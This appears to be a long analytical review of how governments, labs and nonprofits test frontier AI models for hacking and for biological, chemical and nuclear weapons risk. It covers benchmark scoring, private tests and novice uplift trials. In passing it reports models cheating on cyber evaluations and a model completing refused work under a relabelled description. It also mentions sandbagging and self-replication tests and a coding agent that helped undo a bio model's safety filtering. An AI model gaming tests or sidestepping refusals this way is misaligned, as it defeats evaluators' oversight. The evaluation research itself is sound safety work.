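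The assessment also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's overall scale of cyber ability, using only ExploitBench. It placed every other model using more tasks, which covered more kinds of hacking. The American government's rating of a leading Chinese model therefore depended entirely on one university's collection of flaws in a single program. Kimi K3's error bar is wider to account for the small number of tasks, but this type of error bar doesn't account for the tasks all being of the same kind.

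The choice of test can greatly change how two models compare. In CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on CTF-Archive, by 70.5% to 65.6%. Someone with only the CTF-Archive results would have called the models about equal.

ExploitBench may also understate Kimi K3's wider abilities. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that if this is true, Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of those outputs, so Kimi K3 could be good at other things and still poor at exploits. This is speculative, but more kinds of test would help settle it. AISI said it planned to run its own narrow tasks on Kimi K3 once the model's weights were public, and Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according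 to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in private tests by Irregular, an independent firm, which matches the governments' findings. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had failed all of them. Neither model solved anything in open-ended research on real targets.

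### How CAISI puts models on one scale

On CAISI's item-response scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, a model with ability θ has this chance of solving a task of difficulty d:

1 / (1 + 10^((d − θ)/400)).

Chess ratings use the same curve. If a model has an even chance of solving a task and its ability rises by 200 points, the chance becomes 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%.

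Nobody can observe θ or d directly, so CAISI's software estimates them from a table of which models solved which tasks. It calculates the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Results from models that took more than one test put those tests on the same scale. For example, suppose every task within a test is equally hard, and one model solves 50% of test A and 24% of test B. By the formula, the tasks in B are 200 points harder than those in A, so another model that solves 50% of B is 200 points better than the first model, even if it never took A.

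CAISI (2026) published scores of this kind in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. To save work, CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive on DeepSeek V4 Pro and used the same method to estimate the full score, 32%.

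A single ability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies across subjects, or between short and long hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, with scores of 97%, 96% and 96% against 92%, 95% and 94%, although its overall ability score was 199 points lower. The differences in mathematics are small and could be due to chance. But the formula can't represent a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking, which is why CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

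Tests that nearly every model passes are also of little use for this purpose. The information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.014 when p is 98.6%, GLM-5.2's score on one of the mathematics tests. CAISI would need about 18 such questions to learn as much as it would from one that the model had an even chance of getting right. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the same problem in hacking tests. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which could hide a large gap between the two models. Epoch AI could see the gap once it had results from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, another university benchmark.

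The formula is for tasks that a model either passes or fails, but ExploitBench gives partial credit. CAISI could treat each flag as a task or set a pass mark, but its published method doesn't specify which. If it treats flags as tasks, the 16 flags for one flaw count as 16 separate pieces of evidence, which makes Kimi K3's position look more certain than it is.

### What a private test can and cannot settle

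A private test keeps its answers out of training data, but outsiders have to trust that its tasks are fair and its scoring correct.

CAISI used PortBench, a private test it calls "uncontaminated", to dispute Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 codes nearly as well as Opus 4.8. In each task, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another language, and the score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.6 about 60% and Opus 4.8 60.7%. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

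The evidence that GLM-5.2 had memorised the public coding tests is mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software faults, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, close to Opus 4.6's 79%, but it fell far behind Opus 4.6 on the private test, which is what memorisation would produce. However, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on the public test, 8 points above Opus 4.6, and was less than a point ahead on the private one. If a gain that appears only on the public test is a sign of contamination, Opus 4.8 shows it too. Both results could also arise because rewriting a program and fixing a fault are different skills.

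When CAISI ran the public SWE-bench Verified itself, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8. A university could have run the same benchmark and used the result to dispute Z.ai's claim, without access to any secret tests.

DeepSeek's published results put DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Two of CAISI's nine tests were private or partly private, and the model did badly on both, but it also did badly on CTF-Archive, a public test whose results DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, while CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. Outsiders can make the same commitment for free by publishing their list in advance.

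Private tests are also easier to keep private when the model is open. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, so nobody else saw the tasks. It used commercial cloud services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so every PortBench task it gave them passed through someone else's computers. A contract can forbid the provider to keep the tasks, but CAISI still has to trust the provider to comply.

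Anthropic reduced the problem in another way in SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can steal money from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. The version that Cheng and colleagues describe uses only 12 attacks, all reported after 1 January 2026, the latest training-data cutoff of any model they tested. Anthropic published the tasks, so others can check them. But someone will have to collect new attacks for the next generation of models, whose training data may include reports of all 12.

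ExploitBench has no such protection, since the flaws it uses were already public. Lee and Brumley argue that the reshuffled memory defeats copied exploits, and that the successful models seemed to recall general techniques, as a human expert would. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation. Reshuffling stops an exploit that relies on a fixed address, but a well-written published exploit finds the addresses as it runs, so a model could remember most of it and adapt the rest. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 often reconstructed code from memory, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

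### Why GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and then 24%

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in the assessment it finished on 8 July, and at 24.4% in its Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. Neither document explains the change. The most likely reason is that CAISI first averaged several runs and later credited the model with any flag it captured in at least one run.

The arithmetic supports the first half of this explanation. ExploitBench has 41 × 16 = 656 flags, and a single run, or several runs combined, captures a whole number of them. Capturing 140 flags gives 21.3% and capturing 141 gives 21.5%, so the 21.4% score must be an average over more than one run. The later score of 24.4% matches a whole number, 160 flags.

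Combining runs can only raise a score, because a flag that the model captures once in three runs counts in full instead of as a third. CAISI used this rule for GLM-5.3 in September, and its result was 18% higher than the Japanese institute's, which came from a single attempt per task. GLM-5.2's second score is 14% higher than its first. The Japanese institute's corrected score for GLM-5.2, 21.0% from single attempts, is close to CAISI's average.

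The 24.4% could also be due to luck, if it came from one run, or to changes CAISI may have made to its agent. Compression is a less likely cause, since CAISI's compressed copy had matched Z.ai's published scores on two other tests.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, also reports the higher figure, with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3, but Z.ai probably copied these numbers from the governments rather than measuring them again. They match the governments' numbers to the decimal, and the card describes only how Z.ai ran GLM-5.3.

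The choice of rule changes the conclusions people draw. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% by the combined rule, 2.2 times GLM-5.2's combined score and 2.5 times GLM-5.2's average. Both rules are in common use. Lee and Brumley's main results combine three runs, while Epoch AI plots the average. For an attacker who can try three times, the combined score is a better guide than the average, which better reflects what a single attempt will achieve.

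### Tools, coaching and time limits

The software around a model can change the model's score even when the test and the scoring rule stay the same. CAISI turned on an optional ExploitBench setting that sends the model a reminder when it hasn't submitted anything for a while, a warning when time is running out, and a prompt to continue if it stops early.

Without coaching, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro captured at least one third-tier flag on 16 flaws, and GPT-5.5 did so on 13. With coaching, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. Neither model is simply better, but a tester who used only one setting would have concluded that one was. In OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 reached 20 flaws, about as many as with coaching, and cost a fifth as much as in the uncoached runs.

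CAISI had to rebuild the test because it runs its evaluations in Inspect, free testing software that the AI Security Institute (AISI) released in 2024. In Inspect, a tester defines the tasks, the agent and the scoring separately, and the software runs them and keeps the logs. This makes it easy to test two models with the same agent, or one model with two different agents. Since the release, AISI has added dozens of ready-made tests, along with tools for reading transcripts.

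CAISI tuned its Inspect agent to match the original closely, but still got a lower score for Mythos Preview. A security blog's summary, *ExploitBench* (2026), reports that the official leaderboard in May gave that model 9.90 flags out of 16 with coaching, or 62%, while CAISI gave it 57.2%. One possible cause is that a run ends as soon as the model gains full control. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, another version for Inspect, credits such a run with all 16 flags, whereas CAISI describes its score as the share of flags captured. If CAISI didn't add the missing flags, the strongest models it tested lost points for finishing early. GLM-5.2 would be unaffected, because it never gained full control.

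Generality Labs also changed the scoring so that its standard version reports an error, not a score of zero, when a model never submits an exploit for grading. This rule would have exposed the Japanese institute's faulty harness immediately, with 32 errors instead of a score of 0.61. But a model that refuses a task also produces an error, so a tester who ignores the errors will overestimate the model's ability.

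At least three versions of ExploitBench are in use, two of them built on Inspect, and Z.ai ran a fourth set-up with Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent. Shared software makes it easier to find out why two results differ, but only if both testers publish their settings. It also means that a fault in Inspect could distort British, American and university results in the same direction.

Time limits are even harder to reproduce than token limits. ExploitBench stops a model after 300 turns, however long they take. ExploitGym allows two hours, or six in a longer version, so a model on a fast server gets more done. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks in two hours and Kimi K3 solved 36, with the clock adjusted to assume 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, its own model, and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 up to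 288,000. In six hours, Kimi K3 could write up to 864,000, and it solved 70 tasks. With roughly equal numbers of tokens, GLM-5.3 therefore solved 1.5 times as many tasks as Kimi K3, rather than almost three times as many. Z.ai's two-hour comparison is fair for an attacker with little time, but it exaggerates the difference in skill.

### Which threats the tests cover

Two Chinese research groups have published broad assessments that add to the British and American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, scheming and self-replication. A 2026 update covers five and leaves out biology and chemistry. A team led from Fudan University published a safety report in January 2026 on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, including image generators. The team mostly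 tested whether the models respond safely to harmful requests, in several languages and under attack. This tests the models' safeguards but provides little evidence about their capabilities.

| Tester | Cyberattacks | Biology and chemistry | Persuasion | Deception and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Narrow tasks and ranges | Yes | Large-scale experiments | Sabotage, sandbagging, self-replication |
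| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench and CTF-Archive | Refusals of biology questions only | – | – |
| Irregular, on GLM-5.2 | Three private suites | – | – | – |
| Lee and Brumley | 41 flaws in V8 | – | – | – |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | In 2025 | Yes | Scheming, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research |
| Fudan University | Refusals only | Refusals only | – | – |

Hacking is the only area that all the groups tested, and several tested it in depth. An additional tester can start most easily there, because computers can grade exploits automatically and the raw material is free, but would also add the least to coverage there. Shanghai AI Laboratory covers more kinds of threat than CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does, which suggests that breadth depends more on what a group chooses to study than on privileged access.

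A filled cell in the table can still mean that very little was covered. ExploitBench covers one program, and ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs. Neither includes fraud, which AISI studies separately, or the slow work of moving through a company's network, which AISI built its ranges to test.

### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

Even a test that anyone can repeat may measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks' designers had not clearly defined what they meant to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Most were ordinary academic benchmarks, so the review doesn't show that dangerous-capability tests are equally weak, but universities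 supply many of those tests too.

The gap between models on ExploitGym depends on what counts as success. A model has to break into a program and retrieve a flag, and an AI judge then decides whether it used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by this standard but retrieved 226 flags in all, while Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and retrieved 36 flags. Mythos Preview therefore looks about ten times as capable as Opus 4.6 by the strict count and about six times as capable by the looser one. The strict count is better for finding out whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but the looser count seems better for estimating danger, because a model that gets in through a different flaw has still broken in.

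Models can also exploit flaws in the test itself. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model gets the flag through a mistake that only a test designer would make, its success is little evidence that it could succeed outside the test.

Lee and Brumley say ExploitBench doesn't test whether an exploit works when the target's exact version is uncertain, gets past security software, and does something useful afterwards, all of which a real attacker needs. They warn against reading their scores as real-world attack success rates. Their test also supplies the patch, so it is most relevant to systems whose owners haven't installed an available update.

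Better reporting would let readers notice when a test is invalid, though it would not make the test valid. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a reporting standard called STREAM after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and nonprofits. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks in AI companies' model reports, but most of it would apply equally well to hacking. A report that follows STREAM covers which threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and scored it, how they drew out the model's abilities, how humans perform on it, and what result would have changed their conclusion. The standard comes with a three-page template.

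By these criteria, CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does well on settings and scoring, but it gives no human baseline for its cyber tests and doesn't specify what score would have been alarming. GLM-5.2's score also rose three points in two weeks, although the model hadn't changed. The Kimi K3 assessment could have explained the rise with one more sentence on how the institutes combined their runs.

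## Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

Evaluators cannot check a model's advice on biological weapons by following it, as they can check a software exploit by running it on a spare computer, so they rely on substitutes. Exam questions are the cheapest. Tasks for AI agents cost more, and trials in which people do harmless laboratory work with a model's help are the hardest to run. Each type of test gives better evidence about the real danger than the one before, but fewer groups can run it.

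### Knowledge questions

SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety in 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed, and leave out overtly hazardous material. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

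Both scores look low because the marking is strict. Each question comes with several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵, which is 22% when p is 0.74 and 44% when p is 0.85. On that assumption, o3 doubled the experts' score by getting 85% of statements right instead of 74%, which is a clear lead but doesn't amount to twice the knowledge.

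In April 2026, SecureBio (2026) measured a score of 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 54% for its successor. By the same p⁵ calculation, a score of 54% corresponds to judging 88% of statements correctly, about three percentage points more than o3 did 14 months earlier.

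SecureBio puts a margin of ±0.3 points on the April score, which seems very precise for 322 questions. A different set of 322 equally hard questions could easily have moved the score by two or three points, since the standard error, √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), is about 2.8 points. The smaller margin probably measures only how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again.

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI. Models had almost reached the maximum score on two of the three most common public tests, but not on VCT. Ho and Berg also doubted that these tests resemble laboratory work. In one test, models must find errors that the designers planted in published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could read the correct version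 instead.

Their more important point is that low scores are more informative than high ones. A model that does badly on easy questions is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but a model that does well might or might not. Knowledge tests were therefore most useful for ruling out danger, and they lost that use when models overtook the experts. VCT can still rank models, because 54% is far from the maximum, but a government can't determine from a ranking whether any of the models is dangerous.

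Anyone with the questions can run a knowledge test, and a university with a virology department can write one. METR (2026) estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million to create. As with hacking tests, refusals make it hard for outsiders to measure a closed model. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's questions on high-concern pathogens. It still ranks above GPT-5.5 if SecureBio counts only the questions Opus 4 answered, which may have been the easy ones.

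### Tasks for agents

A model that answers questions well may still fail to complete a task. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests an agent on three computer tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, getting an order past DNA suppliers' checks, and programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes these tasks as stand-ins for part of the route to a biological attack.

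The benchmark's developers tried the robot job in a real laboratory. They ran the model's program, showed the model any error messages, and repeated this until the program ran. All three experiments then produced the intended DNA. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3)), so the results show that the model can do the job but not how reliably. The model did worse in simulation, apparently because it didn't always check its own work there, so a tester who relied only on the simulation would have underestimated it.

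SecureBio got much stronger evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol than about GPT-5.5 because it had better access. It could test GPT-5.5 for one week in April, with the filters off but the trained refusals in place. The model wholly or partly refused 23% of the attempts to get past DNA suppliers' checks. It also refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also received a helpful-only version, which set a new record on the supplier task using a known method that SecureBio considers inconvenient in practice. The protected version refused the task outright.

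GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task, offered a safer alternative, and then did much of the original task under the new description. A tester who counts refusals without reading the rest of the answer will overestimate how well the safeguards work.

Most of these tasks do not require a laboratory. A university could run them on an open model after removing its refusals. RAND, an American research institute, has done related work. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents can take the first steps in using specialised biological design software, and they recommend testing whether agents can also produce designs with it.

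### Novices at a computer

The next level of testing is an uplift trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours to complete the longest set. The researchers came from SecureBio, the company Scale AI, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without models on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

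The trial was small. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each. A few participants found some of the public test questions online. Everyone also knew which condition they were in, so those without models may have tried less hard.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. This weakens the trial as evidence about what novices can do, because a novice can get the model's score on a written test by copying its answer, but in a laboratory would have to carry out the advice. The trial probably measures how willing people are to trust a model as well as how much it helps them.

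About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Finding this took only ordinary users, and a test with the filters switched off would have missed it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person trial in its field. Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In one, the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory tested ten of its own employees.

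Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they received goals but no instructions. The five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus, and together they imitated the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site registered its main measure in advance so that it could not switch to a more favorable one later.

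Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed all three central tasks, which was the main measure. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Active Site tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

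Nine successes are too few to rule out a meaningful effect. Active Site had planned for 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them. At the rates it actually saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase from p₁ = 6.6% to p₂ = 13.2%, using the same kind of one-sided test, the number of people needed in each group is about

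(1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)².

This comes to about 250 people per group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean the models had no effect.

The result was still informative, because many people had expected more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey taken before the results came out, of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of novices to finish without models and 27% to finish with them. Few novices finished in either group, so the forecasters had overestimated the novices as well as the models.

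The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Its funders were Sentinel Bio, which supports biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies had an interest in a reassuring result, but the registered measure and blind assessment made it hard to get one by selecting convenient data. The funders had no authority over the design, but each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A group that wants to be fully independent should not give its funders seats on such a board.

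### Bad advice or lack of practice

The novices may have failed because laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by doing and can't learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation.

A later analysis found that wrong advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. The researchers focused on how participants chose materials for one of the central tasks, a step that involved no manual work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the laboratory bench.

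Many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was 41%, compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. The true rate for an average novice is probably lower than 41%, because the 29 may have been more capable than the others. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025.

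This makes the trial a poor guide to current models. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models could raise the success rate without improving anyone's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift, but no one seems to have published results from a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results support this only in part. Of the novices without models, more than half learned to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult, but fewer than 7% completed the three central tasks in eight weeks. They were also given a working laboratory and all the materials, which someone starting alone would have to obtain.

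### Trials with experts

The published trials of whether models help trained biologists seem to involve only written plans, not laboratory work. In a trial Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with PhDs planned how to carry out catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. OpenAI has also run a trial in which biologists wrote plans.

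This is a serious gap, because experts need less help to become dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts mostly gain speed, breadth and help with problems, while specialists in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can be useful to people who already know how to do the work, although the experiment didn't measure uplift for malicious experts.

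Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, writes that Anthropic found five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Only a company that monitors its own service could have found them, because universities can't see other people's conversations with a closed model. Nobody can see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

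A laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run, according to METR's account, which was written by one of the Active Site trial's authors. Experts are more difficult to recruit than students, success is hard to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure, and the results themselves could be dangerous. Trials with experts therefore probably need government involvement, while universities and nonprofits can continue to run trials with novices.

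### Timing and the special problem of open models

The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. METR therefore proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests predict real uplift. Between trials, developers would use the quicker tests to make release decisions. If a trial showed that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, its developer could strengthen the safeguards.

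METR points out that this works only if the release is at least partly reversible. An open release can't be reversed, so a trial would have to come first. Reflection attempted a small trial of this kind with its model Beam. In the trial, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices wrote plans for a biological task with help from either a pre-release version of Beam or the open model Kimi K3, but did no laboratory work. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, so the rest of the group scored only about 10 points combined.

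Reflection acknowledges that the results are not statistically significant, but still concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial doesn't support that conclusion because it was too small and compared the two models with each other instead of with the internet alone, so it could not have measured uplift from either. At most, it gives weak evidence about whether Beam adds to the danger Kimi K3 already poses. Reflection is now starting laboratory trials for more capable models.

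Universities are well placed to run laboratory trials with novices because they have teaching laboratories, safety officers, ethics boards and plenty of students. METR thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can organise such a trial, not money. A university could repeat Active Site's trial with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 without asking either model's developer.

### Models trained on biological data

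Other AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and developers often publish their weights. Researchers use these models to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. As a safeguard, developers commonly leave data on dangerous organisms out of the training set, hoping to make the model less useful for designing anything harmful.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether filtering training data keeps dangerous abilities out of biological models. The researchers came from universities, nonprofits and Scale AI. Their test, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model handles virus sequences, mutation effects and virulence. When they trained filtered models further on relevant data, the missing abilities sometimes came back quickly. Some of the information also seemed to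 be present before any retraining, because a simple statistical method could extract it from the models' activations.

The models were public, so the academic and nonprofit researchers who did this work didn't need a government laboratory or a developer's permission. They were the first to find an important weakness in this area, and AISI's similar warning about filtered protein models came out eleven months later.

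In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black then tested how much skill it takes to undo the filtering. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to retrain a filtered model over one weekend for about $760. The agent never refused. The retrained model improved on the data used for training, but its gain on new data was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The experiment is therefore better evidence that retraining has become easy than that the retrained model is dangerous. The researchers think this model adds little risk because better ones are already public.

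They also cite an estimate that developers safety-tested fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases, although more than 100 researchers had endorsed such testing. Government institutes could not examine every such model. Most of these models are much smaller than a large chatbot and cheaper to run, so universities could do much of this testing.

### What the testers publish

SecureBio, CAISI and SaferAI have all published results on biological risk, but they measured different things. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares how often 52 models from ten developers refuse 542 prompts written by fifteen experts. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts, at least when the user is a member of the public, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model reached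 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. If SecureBio used all 398 prompts, the margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so chance can't explain the difference. Closed models' refusal rates also changed during the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by almost 30% in three months after Google added filters, while GPT-5.5 Pro's and Grok 4.20's fell. If another group gets a different result, it might have tested a different set of filters, and both results could be correct. Testing for refusals needs only ordinary access, so many groups could share the work of repeating it every month.

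CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The test would therefore overstate the danger of a model that gives detailed but wrong answers, and might understate the danger of one that gives brief but correct ones. CAISI published no score for GLM-5.2's ability to help with biological weapons.

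SaferAI measured ability as well. According to The Next Web, it found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and refused none of the "dual-use" tasks, which a legitimate scientist might also want help with. CAISI chose its questions for their sensitivity, and the model refused some of them. Together, the results are worrying because SaferAI's suggests that the model is capable and CAISI's suggests that it often complies with sensitive requests, but neither shows how often it answers dangerous questions correctly.

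| Tester | Model and access | What the test measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol before release, filters off, plus a helpful-only version | Knowledge and agent tasks | Whether novices could use the answers |
| SecureBio (BioTIER) | 52 open and closed models | Refusals | Quality of answers; resistance to jailbreaks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on its own servers | Compliance and detail | Accuracy |
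| SaferAI, as told by The Next Web | GLM-5.2 | Ability and refusals on dual-use tasks | Refusals when the purpose is openly harmful |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 closed models, filters off | Novices' success in a laboratory | Effect of newer models; effect on experts |

SecureBio's pre-release reports give the most detail on ability. It chose its own methods, but it needed OpenAI's agreement to test the models.

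### Chemical weapons

Public testing covers chemical weapons much less than biological ones. The WMDP benchmark, one of the three common tests that Ho and Berg reviewed, has 408 questions on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than practical work. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics but has not yet done so. There seems to be no published chemical trial comparable to Active Site's.

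University chemists could help fill this gap by writing questions about ordinary laboratory problems, or by designing trials that use harmless substances but require similar skills. Chemical weapons specialists would still need to tell them which skills matter, and some of that advice would be sensitive. CAISI tests for chemical risks, but its GLM-5.2 report contains no chemical results, so outsiders can't tell how well the government covers the subject.

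### Nuclear weapons

Outside testers can contribute least on nuclear weapons. A tester has to know whether an answer about weapon design is right, and the people who know this hold security clearances. A university physicist could judge whether the physics makes sense, but might not recognise the detail that turns a plausible design into a working one. Writing an answer key could also be illegal. US law treats much information about weapon design as secret no matter who produces it, although the courts have never fully settled how this applies to private citizens.

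The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, began working with Anthropic in 2024. Its staff tested Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for dangerous conversations, written so that the company could use it without seeing classified information. Anthropic used the list to build a filter meant to distinguish those conversations from ordinary questions about nuclear power, medicine or history.

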